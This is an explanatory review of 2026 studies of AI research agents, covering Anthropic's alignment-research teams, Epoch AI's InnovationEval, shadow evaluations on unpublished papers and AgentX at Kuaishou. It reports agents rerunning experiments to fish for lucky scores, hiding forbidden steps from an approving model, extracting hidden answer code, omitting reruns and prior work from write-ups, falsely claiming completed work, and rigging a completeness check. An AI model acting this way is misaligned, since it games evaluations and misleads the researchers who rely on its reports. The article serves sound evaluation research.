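In April, Wen and colleagues found that a team of nine agents did better when each agent was given a different starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. The directions were all short and vague. Clark quotes one as "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation". A second team of nine received no directions, and its agents soon concentrated on a few ideas, particularly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. This team scored just under 0.7, almost three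 times the human baseline, compared with 0.97 for the directed team.

To measure this, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the ideas into eleven families and tracked the entropy of the mix. Only the directed team's ideas stayed diverse. But the study had just one team of each kind, so the difference in scores may be partly due to luck.

The August study ran the test more times and found no benefit. On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues ran seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all five agents shared one idea, and seven in which each agent had a different idea. The teams with five ideas began with an entropy of 1.9 bits, about what equal use of four families of methods would give. The teams with one shared idea began at 1.5 bits, or about three families. This difference disappeared by the time the teams had tried about 20 methods, and all the teams ended up using little more than one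 family. The unguided teams scored slightly higher, but the differences in score were not statistically significant.

The kind of guidance may explain the different outcomes. The August teams received complete methods, while the April agents received vague directions and had to work out the details. During development of the April system, Wen and colleagues also tried giving agents a large pool of specific ideas, which worked much worse than vague directions. Requiring agents to follow a fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing worked worse than having no set workflow, because it pushed them into full training runs before they had tested an idea in a small experiment. These observations come from development runs, though, and the two studies also differed in tasks and models.

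The August agents improved even though their methods converged. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique, which trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as surprising, the best sycophancy score rose from 23% to 34%, but the resulting model did worse on Petri. On power seeking, the benchmark score stayed at 41% and the Petri result improved a lot.

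### Cheating in the transcripts

After the August runs, an AI monitor read the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full. It confirmed cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Some attempts fell into more than one category:

- In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Agents in Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method also used reruns to exploit noise.
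- In ten cases, the agent wrote training data that imitated the format of a benchmark.
- In eight cases, it tried to disguise a forbidden step from the model that approved the code.

None of these attempts became a reported result. Only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well.

The 2.4% includes only the cheating the monitor recognized, so the true rate may be higher. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning. However, *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that current agents are not good enough at locating reward hacks. The agents and the final reviewer were also the same model. Bowkis and colleagues warn that models with shared weights and training may make correlated mistakes, and a reviewer could then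 miss tricks the agents consider acceptable.

### Training a version of Claude Opus 4.8

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents could improve much larger models. Teams of twelve agents spent a week each on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, working on ten kinds of harm at once and using Petri to score the results. The best accepted models closed 22% and 39% of the gap on a combined measure.

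On the smaller model, another submission scored 48%, but the evaluator rejected it because the model had started refusing harmless requests. Excessive refusal was a factor in 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. Refusing more requests is the easiest way for a model to look safe, and without this check the loop would have selected a less helpful model.

In the last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, that had been through some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual process. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. Training on the best one, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which went through the full process.

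This is an impressive result for so little data, but the comparison again favours the agent. Sonnet 5 optimized the Petri score directly, and the 65% comes from its best-scoring attempt. Anthropic calls the dataset roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but the experiment covered only ten failures, and the production procedure must address many others. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

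## Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method

Anthropic judged its agents' methods mainly by benchmark scores, whether or not the ideas were new. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, made novelty part of the task in a test called InnovationEval. Agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that neither of the two models tested came close, and that both described their results misleadingly.

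### The method to match

The human technique is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). A model attempts a problem and receives feedback, such as an error message or a correct solution from another of its attempts. Given this feedback, the same model recalculates the probability of each token in its original attempt, and training moves the model towards those new probabilities.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give an example in which Qwen3-8B wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to *n*. The feedback was that the list should not include *n*. With this feedback, the model gave a lower probability to the faulty part of the code and left most of the rest alone. Each token receives the credit

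log [ *p*(token with feedback) / *p*(token without feedback) ]

which is negative if the feedback makes the token less likely.

The usual alternative, GRPO, gives every token in an attempt the same credit, based on whether the whole attempt did better than the model's other attempts at the problem. If all the attempts fail, the model learns nothing from them. In tests by Hübotter and colleagues, SDPO scored 48.8% on programming problems, and an improved version of GRPO scored 41.2%. On science questions and tool use, SDPO scored 70.2% and the improved GRPO scored 66.6%.

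### The task

Epoch told GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. Post-training techniques are applied to a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The agents had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

One of Hübotter and colleagues' runs on science questions took about six hours on four GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours, so a budget of 3,000 GPU-hours is enough for only about 125 runs of that size. The same budget would allow 36,000 of autoresearch's five-minute experiments. An agent developing a post-training method therefore can't rely on testing hundreds of small changes in full-length runs. It has to choose its experiments well or find short ones that predict the results of long ones.

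### Adjusting for training time

Epoch scored each method by how much of SDPO's improvement over the baseline it achieved. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35%. But it made training much slower, and a model usually improves with more training even if the method is no better. For example, in Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's chemistry score from 65.9% after one hour of training to 74.5% after five.

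Suppose the baseline scores 60 after five hours and SDPO scores 70. A new method scores 63.5 after the same number of training steps, so it achieves 35% of SDPO's gain. But if those steps took eight hours, the new method had three extra hours. After five hours it might have scored only 61.5, or 15% of the gain.

When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times, Sol's share fell to 15%. That figure also excludes the part of the method that they considered outside the task's scope, so slower training may not explain the whole drop. Even the 15% is weak evidence of invention, because Sol seems to have achieved it by copying earlier methods.

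Epoch's figure for Fable 5 is about 2% of SDPO's gain, which is effectively no improvement. Hübotter and colleagues measured a gain of 7.6 points from SDPO on programming problems. If the gain in Epoch's test were the same, 15% of it would be 1.1 points and 2% would be 0.15 points.

### Fishing for lucky runs

When the agents struggled to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones, as some of Anthropic's agents had done. Their transcripts contain evidence that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training).

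Results from *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggest how much this can matter. The study used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on four science subjects and on tool use, with four seeds for each. The standard deviation between seeds averaged about 2.2 points, so reporting the best of four runs of the same method on each task would add about 2.2 points to the average score. In Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, SDPO beat GRPO by an average of only 1.7 points on the same five tasks with the same model. Someone could therefore appear to match SDPO by running GRPO four times and reporting the best result on each task. These figures don't show how much Sol and Fable 5 gained this way.

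Repeating a run is good practice if the researcher reports the average. The better speedrun agents repeated runs to check borderline gains, but Sol and Fable 5 did it to get a favorable result.

Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking but leave open how far it was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The quotation from Fable 5 makes confusion less likely in its case. On separate software tasks, the independent evaluator METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

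METR estimated how long a task Sol can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers neither figure reliable. It also notes that the prompts and the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats, so Sol's rate could be different with other prompts or wording.

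### What the write-ups left out

Owen and Bye found no directly false statements in how the write-ups presented the methods. The closest was Fable 5's claim that its method had improved performance. A run may well have reached the higher score, but because of luck rather than the method.

Most of the problems were omissions. Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol did not mention its own at all. Both described their methods' mechanisms in detail without making clear that those mechanisms did little. They barely acknowledged earlier work, even where their reasoning showed that they had based their methods on it.

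An omission is harder to catch than a false number. A reviewer can check a reported score against the training log and find that it is correct, but still not know that the agent ran the same experiment several times and chose the best result. To find the true effect, Epoch's staff had to:

- read the transcripts to find the repeated runs and the agents' reasons for them
- exclude improvements that came from repetition
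- compare the methods with the baseline at similar training times
- establish how much the mechanism presented as the innovation had contributed
- trace the methods back to earlier work that the write-ups had not credited

Owen and Bye argue that the need for such checks makes the agents less useful for research. The checks are most burdensome when most ideas fail, as they do in research, because staff have to do them even to learn that a method achieved nothing.

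### Models that knew the answer

By the time Epoch finished its report, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1. Both models' training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorized its details. Epoch expected the task to be easier for them because they no longer had to invent the method, but neither fully solved it.

Astra got the highest score with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Owen and Bye attribute most of that score to memorization. Astra searched the starting code for "SDPO" while it worked, but in its write-up it didn't mention SDPO or disclose that the method was based on existing work. This omission would mislead a reader who didn't know the SDPO paper more than the ones in Sol's write-up, because Astra's method worked better and would look like a real discovery.

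Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments with negative results. It then presented a different change as its main novelty, although that change contributed little to its score.

Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but the model still fell short of the published SDPO score. This test better isolates the effect of knowing the method than comparing Astra and Fable 5.1 with the earlier models, because it uses the same model that failed without the paper. Astra and Fable 5.1 differ from the earlier models in general ability as well as in what they know.

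### Having an idea and making it work

Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as does having them. This is plausible given how much work SDPO took beyond its central idea. To make training more stable, Hübotter and colleagues had to keep the version of the model that reads the feedback from changing too quickly, for example by averaging its weights over time, and use a different measure of the distance between the two sets of probabilities. They also tuned the hyperparameters. An agent that implements only the central idea could easily get a worse result than the baseline and conclude that the idea does not work.

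That may be what happened to Fable 5.1. The speedrun agents made a similar mistake when they rejected new optimizers without re-tuning the learning rate. In both cases, the difficult part is deciding whether a bad result comes from the idea, a bug or the wrong settings.

So "carrying out" an idea means more than writing code that runs. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do all the engineering for two research projects without help but made little progress on the research questions. Human ideas did not improve the results of the agents that Chen and colleagues tested, so ideas were not the obvious constraint there either. But those agents had short training runs, so they could recover from a wrong conclusion faster than an agent whose runs each last several hours.

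Other tests give conflicting results on how well current models design and interpret experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's own work. Fable 5.1 and Astra roughly tied for first. The leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, but models fell short when they had to design informative experiments and interpret the results. Each model attempted each task only once.

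TasteVal, a benchmark from P-Zero Research, produced a contrasting result, according to *Import AI 476* (Clark, 2026). The benchmark gives models a fixed research problem and measures how well they design a series of experiments and draw conclusions from them. Claude Opus 5.5 did significantly better than a baseline from 24 experts, at about a thirtieth of their cost per attempt. Its advantage was equivalent to having 2.3 times as much computing power (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

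The disagreement may come partly from the tasks, since TasteVal supplies the problem, whereas Epoch's agents also had to find an approach worth testing. Owen and Bye also did not test Opus 5.5, and Clark reports that scores on TasteVal have been doubling every three months. The poor results of Sol and Fable 5 may therefore already understate what the best models can do.

### Is SDPO a good yardstick?

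InnovationEval has used only one target so far, and its value is disputed. For programming problems, Hübotter and colleagues trained models on every problem in the set, with half of each problem's test cases hidden, then scored them on the same problems with all the test cases. These scores do not measure how well the models solve new problems. Adhinarta and colleagues instead trained models on half of the problems and tested them on both halves. The table shows how scores changed over 200 training steps, in percentage points.

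| Model | SDPO, training problems with hidden test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO made all three models better at the problems they had trained on and worse at new ones. On the training problems, SDPO was ahead of GRPO after 80 steps, roughly where Hübotter and colleagues made their comparison, but GRPO overtook it with the two Qwen models after about 160 steps.

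The pattern was similar for science questions and tool use. Both methods did about equally well on the subject a model had trained on. But SDPO lowered the average score on the other subjects by 7 to 17 points in four of five cases, while GRPO changed it by about two points at most.

These results make the percentages harder to interpret. Each score is a share of SDPO's advantage over GRPO, so if that advantage depends on the choice of test problems and the length of training, the score does too. On new programming problems, SDPO does worse than GRPO, so such a percentage would be meaningless. A method that generalized better than SDPO could also get a low score on a test that favours SDPO. The negative results from Fable 5.1's experiments might even have been partly right, depending on what it measured.

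A score below SDPO's is therefore weaker evidence of a failure of execution, though Sol's and Fable 5's methods still improved little on the baseline they had to beat. A stronger test would have people reimplement SDPO from the paper with the same code, budget and evaluation as the agents. If they also fell short of the published score, the paper's details or the evaluation would be part of the reason for the agents' lower scores.

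### Few runs and a short shelf life

Research agents can fail in most runs and occasionally do very well, so a few runs may not show what they can do. *ResearchGym* (2026), an earlier test that also withheld a paper's method, ran a GPT-5 agent three times on each of five tasks. The agent beat the baseline in only one of the 15 runs, but in that run it also beat the human solution. An agent that succeeds a third of the time would still fail three times in a row 30% of the time. InnovationEval is therefore better evidence that Sol and Fable 5 invent methods unreliably than that they could never match a method like SDPO.

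The ban on internet access also put the agents at a disadvantage, because they had only older training data to build on, while human researchers can read the latest papers. Adhinarta and colleagues cite three groups that published forms of self-distillation in 2026, which suggests that the idea was already within reach of people following the field. Allowing internet access would create a different problem, because the agents could find the SDPO paper.

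Epoch plans to repeat the test and will need new target papers. Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably learned about SDPO before Epoch finished writing up the first results, so the original task can no longer show whether the newest models could have invented SDPO.

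## Agents given the research questions of two unpublished papers

Epoch AI's agents had to invent a method, but they could measure whether it beat a baseline. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without such a measure. They gave each agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade what the agent wrote. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original study without seeing the study. In both cases they tried, the agent did the engineering without help, but the paper's authors clearly rejected the result.

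### Why not a metric or peer review?

A fixed metric is objective and easy to apply, but open research questions don't have one. The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to a conference whose reviewers don't know who wrote them. In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three papers by a later version of its AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, with some human help on the manuscript.

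Kirgis and colleagues consider such acceptances weak evidence. Conferences receive so many papers that they use software to assign reviewers, who often know little about the topic. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, does not expect reviewers to verify every line. Acceptance also depends heavily on luck. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. That is a high rate because most papers are rejected. If each committee accepts 25 out of 100 papers and they disagree on 25, each rejects half of the papers the other accepts.

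Agents can also produce papers cheaply, which lets developers exploit this luck. If a bad paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten such papers has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted, and doesn't have to mention the rejections. The same selection effect inflates the best score in an experiment loop.

Researchers with an unpublished paper have spent months on its question and can judge the agent's answer in detail. The agent cannot find their answer online or remember it from training. Epoch ran into the problem of remembered answers when newer models turned out to know SDPO.

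### The two questions

The first question, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled through the model's weights. One way to do this is to fine-tune a model on formal text and subtract the old weights from the new ones. The difference is a direction in weight space, and adding more or less of it should make the model more or less formal. The agent had to produce a method, show whether the traits could be combined independently, and test whether they affected at least one behaviour the model had not been trained for.

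The second question, from Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and colleagues, concerned TabPFN and similar models for tabular data. These models read a set of labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows without further training. Their accuracy can fall without warning when the new rows come from a different population, such as patients who are older than those in a hospital's labelled records.

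The agent had to design an alarm for this. The alarm could not use the correct labels for the new rows, because these usually arrive late or not at all. It had to stay silent when the data changed but the predictions were still accurate, and exploit a property that ordinary prediction models lack.

### The set-up

Both main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 at extra-high reasoning effort in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each agent had a Linux machine, access to the open web, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and additional credit for renting GPUs. It could delegate work to subagents, other instances of the model with their own instructions, and could check its spending and remaining time at any point. It could also send drafts for review to a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and the NeurIPS review form, and to three outside AI reviewing services.

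The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped to set the budgets. The agents had five days. They submitted papers that their own reviewer had rated "Weak Reject", along with plans for what they would do with more time, so Kirgis and colleagues gave them a sixth day. People intervened in two other ways, by patching a bug in OpenClaw and by asking the agents to rewrite their papers because the prose was inscrutable. None of the guidance concerned the research questions.

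### The grades

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the personality paper, and Nguyen reviewed the TabPFN paper.

| Criterion | Personality paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

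Africa objected that the agent had chosen its traits, data and measures with little justification. The agent trained the model on text full of words typical of a trait such as formality, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list of such vocabulary. A model could therefore score well by using those words without becoming more formal in any other way. The agent also found that changing the weights gave no better control than activation steering, an existing technique that adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs, so Africa was unsure what problem the method solved.

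The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could. Nguyen called this generalization "a huge leap", though the experiments were probably right, since those signals also fail in Nguyen's own experience. The agent then proposed an alarm based only on the model's predictions, which Nguyen recognized as either an existing method or part of one. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real ones, where 0.5 is chance.

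The agents handled the engineering much better. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed every technical fault except the OpenClaw bug. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the problem to a missing system directory. Before the runs, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that at least one agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix.

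Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant reward hacking. In five cases subagents invented or misrepresented results, but the main agent was instructed to check their work and caught all five. Both reviewers thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, so the problems arose later in the research.

### Five ways the research went wrong

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), two of the study's authors, write in their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the team spent more than a hundred hours analysing the logs. The team identified five kinds of failure.

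Poor judgement about what is publishable led both agents to draw conclusions from weak evidence. They tested their best and most ambitious hypotheses first, on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, and dropped them when the results disappointed, which left them with their weakest ideas. The personality agent also drew a hasty conclusion from some basic positive results. It had planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods, but settled on the first method after five hours.

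The agents were also uncreative when an experiment was badly designed. The personality agent was trying to show that traits carry over to behaviours it had not trained for, but an early test found no effect. Africa thought the small, hand-written training datasets were largely to blame. The agent repeated the negative result on larger models instead of building better datasets. The study's coauthors disagree about the cause of such failures, and some prefer to call them "epistemic lock-in", meaning that the agent could no longer consider alternatives to its first framing of the problem.

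Weak backtracking was clearest in the TabPFN run. The agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours. It still had more than 100 hours left, but it never changed course again and wrote up the failures as a negative result. It could have given a fresh subagent the original question without the history of failed attempts, since it routinely used subagents for other work. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the agent had to submit a paper, which may have encouraged the negative result.

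Both agents managed time and money badly. Each had a model budget of $3,000, of which the personality agent spent just over a third and the TabPFN agent about 41%. One agent declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text about people, who cannot revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

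Finally, the agents drifted from their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent had one paid credit for refine.ink, the best of the outside reviewing services, but only one agent used its credit. On runs this long, the scaffold has to condense the history to fit the model's context window, and instructions can get lost. The scaffold also contributed to the short exploration. It was supposed to prevent the agents from writing for the first 48 hours, but a subagent could lift the restriction by rating the exploration as sufficient.

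### Why criticism did not help

The agents' own reviewer had spotted many of the faults that Africa and Nguyen later raised. It pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics does not show that nothing would work, and that a fixed word list might not measure the intended trait. It noticed that the TabPFN agent had compared its alarm with its own versions of rival methods instead of their published code. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision.

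The agents responded mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. This made the papers more honest, and Nguyen praised how fully the TabPFN paper stated its limitations, but it did not fix the experiments. If six signals fail, an agent can limit its conclusion to those six, but it could have answered the question only by looking for a seventh.

The form of the reviews probably contributed. They listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave both kinds similar weight. A verdict of "Weak Reject" also suggests that a paper needs only a little more work, whereas the human reviewers saw little worth saving. One outside service, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports even though the other reviewers disagreed.

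The agents did respond to some criticism. After a first review of 3 out of 10, the personality agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer had asked for. A later comparison with a rival method overturned its main claim. In the extra day, it tested a new method for nine hours on three GPUs and reported that the method had failed. These were serious attempts, but most of them tested the existing approach more thoroughly instead of replacing it.

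Kirgis and colleagues see a gap between agents' ability to judge research and their ability to produce it. If AI reviewers are reliable, developers could use their verdicts to train better research agents. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with the same time and model budget, using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. If the agent stopped early, the software had another instance of the model review the paper, then gave the agent the review and had it continue working.

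This prevented the agent from finishing with money left over, but the agent then spent too quickly, using up the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours remaining. It spent most of the money trying different hypotheses and left only a few hundred dollars for writing. The experiments were again too small to support firm conclusions, the paper contained no new method, and some of its figures were badly formatted. The agent did find and use a real dataset in which the population had changed, whereas the Opus agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

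### How much can two papers show?

Before the runs, the median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of a weak accept or better. An agent with that success rate would fail on both papers about half the time, so the two rejections alone are weak evidence of how often agents succeed. The logs are stronger evidence because they show similar mistakes on different questions and with different models. But they cover only two questions, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that people reading the logs for failures may notice the ones they expect.

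The two graders were not neutral either, since they knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own answers to the questions, and are coauthors of the study. Africa's notes include a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which critics could see as attachment to the original. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were plainly poor and that other experts can judge them. The excessive length, hand-picked traits and overbroad conclusion do not depend on which approach the graders preferred. But when the study came out, outsiders could check only the personality paper, because the team withheld the agent's TabPFN paper and its detailed logs until the original was public.

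The study also lacks a human comparison. The original authors worked for months and used far more GPU time, and nobody asked a researcher to answer either question in six days. Kirgis and colleagues argue that more time would not have helped the agents, since they left resources unused and the reviewers objected mainly to their choice of experiments. That is plausible, but it does not show how well a person would have done under the same conditions. In a fairer test, independent experts would judge papers by agents and by people on the same question, without knowing which were which.

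The scaffold is a more serious concern. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the personality run, and each restart erased some of the agent's context. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because the run with fewer restarts was no better, but a comparison with one run per question is weak evidence. The Codex run is better evidence, since it used different software and had many of the same problems.

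Cong Lu, who helped create the AI Scientist, argues that a more restrictive scaffold would easily fix some of the faults (Huxiu, *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究*, 2026, a Chinese translation of a *Nature* news story). This is convincing for page limits, unused review credits and budgeting, which ordinary software can enforce, but less so for choosing good data or recognizing that an approach has failed. After their pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold. The model made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none seemed to fix the underlying problems.

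Kapoor and Narayanan are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they say this view could have influenced the study. They recruited collaborators with other views and want people who disagree with them to help run future evaluations.

### What it would mean for the pace of AI research

Kapoor and Narayanan connect the result to Amdahl's law, which gives the overall gain from speeding up part of a process:

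overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster that part gets. If engineering takes 80% of a research project and agents do it 100 times faster, the whole project goes only 4.8 times faster, because the other 20% takes as long as before.

The calculation holds only if progress depends on the slow part. Kirgis and colleagues accept that it might not, since a company could perhaps get far by having agents improve measurable things such as training efficiency. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that this would lead to explosive progress, but the two case studies do not test whether it would.

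### Newer models on 15 open problems

Kapoor told *Nature* in August that the team was testing better models, improving the scaffold and collecting more papers. No results seem to have appeared by early December. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of a similar kind by a different team. Lee, Kim and colleagues asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. The scientists also specified what a successful paper would have to do.

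Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, and none of the 135 papers met every condition. The agents had no time limit, and the software relaunched an agent up to five times if it judged its work incomplete. The agents also knew the conditions in advance, so they needed less judgement about what would count as success than Kirgis and colleagues' agents did.

The zero partly reflects strict marking, because a paper failed if it missed a single item. Newer models are getting closer to passing. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, met 84% of the items specific to each problem, and four of its 15 papers met at least 90% of the scientific success conditions. Claude Opus 4.8, the model in Kirgis and colleagues' main runs, met 60% of the problem-specific items and never reached 90% of the success conditions.

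Lee and colleagues read 64 runs closely and found familiar weaknesses. Agents checked their own work too leniently in 58 runs and failed to backtrack in 34. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol identified that its method had missed its targets but wrote the paper anyway. In another, Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule and then built a completeness check from that schedule, so the check showed all 41 scheduled runs as done.

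Lee and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 falsely claimed to have completed work in nine of its 15 papers, Opus 5.5 in two and Astra in one. In their earlier study, Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresentation in Opus 4.8's final papers. Their explicit instruction to double-check subagents may have helped. Lee and colleagues also required many more specific files and records, which gave agents more opportunities to claim something they had not done.

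Astra also served as the judge, so it may have favoured its own work. To test the judging, Lee and colleagues gave the scientists anonymous papers by three other agents. The automated verdicts matched all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal. But none of those papers passed, so the test cannot show whether the judge would recognize a good one.

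## Agents in daily use at a recommender service, OpenAI and Anthropic

Most tests of research agents give them one task and a fixed budget. In daily use at companies, employees choose what to delegate, step in when something goes wrong, and put the useful results into products or new models. Figures on such use at three companies appeared in 2026. The developers of AgentX, which works on the recommendations in the Chinese video app Kuaishou, measured their own system, and OpenAI measured its own agents. The outside evaluator METR measured agent use at Anthropic, but Anthropic could remove non-public information before METR published.

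### How an idea moves through AgentX

A recommender system scores videos and shows each user the ones that score highest. *AgentX* (2026) describes a group of agents that change the scoring code and evaluate the changes with A/B tests, in which some users get the new version, others keep the old one, and the company compares their behaviour. These tests measure watch time or revenue in the live service, so they come closer to what the company wants than a validation score does.

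Each idea goes through five steps:

1. An engineer sets a goal, such as more watch time. An agent writes down what it may change and which other metrics must not suffer. It then proposes a batch of ideas, drawing on records of past experiments, documentation of the system, usage data and research papers.
2. Software checks whether the platform can run each idea. A person then approves, revises, defers or rejects the ones that remain.
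3. A second agent writes the code. It has to look up every data field before using it, because earlier versions invented plausible field names, and such code can run without an error while reading meaningless data. The new feature stays off until someone switches it on for a test.
4. A third agent manages the A/B test. It rejects a change that harms one of the protected metrics, even if the main metric improves.
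5. A successful change goes to a launch review. The system also records failures, so that later proposals do not repeat them.

In one case, the goal was to raise watch time while keeping the number of videos shown stable. The agent proposed five ideas and chose to favour videos that people share, save or replay. If *P* measures how often they do this, the first version was

new score = old score × (1 + *βP*)

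where *β* sets the size of the boost. User watch time rose by 0.021% and per-capita watch time, a separate metric, by 0.034%. Both gains were too small to be statistically reliable, and the number of active devices fell slightly. The agent concluded that the formula also boosted bait-like videos, which people share without valuing them. The second version was

new score = *B* × (1 + *β*(*u*) × max(*P* − *τ*, 0))

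Here *τ* is a threshold that *P* has to exceed, *β*(*u*) varies with how active the user is, and *B* is a different base score, aimed at watch time. If *β* is 0.2 and *τ* is 0.5, a video with *P* = 0.8 gets a 6% boost, down from 16% in the first version, and a video with *P* = 0.4 gets no boost, down from 8%.

This time user watch time rose by 0.071% and the protected metrics stayed stable. But the agent had changed the threshold, the weight and the base score together, so the test cannot show which of them helped. The system still stored the result as a lesson recommending all three changes, and later proposals may build on it.

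### Volume and hit rate

The trial lasted three weeks and used three "workers", each a copy of the system running its own loop. Most of the ideas were for Kuaishou's main feed, and 13 were for its local-services business.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas proposed | 374 | |
| Passed review | 106 | 28.34% |
| Coded and launched as experiments | 100 | 94.3% |
| Good enough to roll out to all users | 10 | about 10% |

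The AgentX team also compares one worker with one engineer who works by hand.

| Per week | AgentX worker | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments running at once | 12 | 1.5 |
| Successful launches | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| Share of ideas that led to a launch | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| Gain in time spent in the app | 0.0623% | 0.0167% |

Engineers' hit rate was about 1.9 times AgentX's, but AgentX ran eight times as many experiments at once. These differences alone would give AgentX about four times as many launches (8 × 0.53). The table shows almost 14 times as many because an AgentX worker also got through ideas faster. It handled about 42 ideas a week, compared with 1.6 for an engineer, a figure inferred from the engineer's launches and hit rate. That is 26 times as many ideas, which gives about 14 times as many launches (26 × 0.53).

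However, AgentX's launches produced smaller gains on average. Dividing the weekly gain by the number of launches gives about 0.06% of app time for an AgentX launch and 0.21% for an engineer's. AgentX's total gain was still 3.7 times larger because it had 14 times as many launches. An engineer's average idea produced about seven times as much gain as one from AgentX, but AgentX had 26 times as many ideas.

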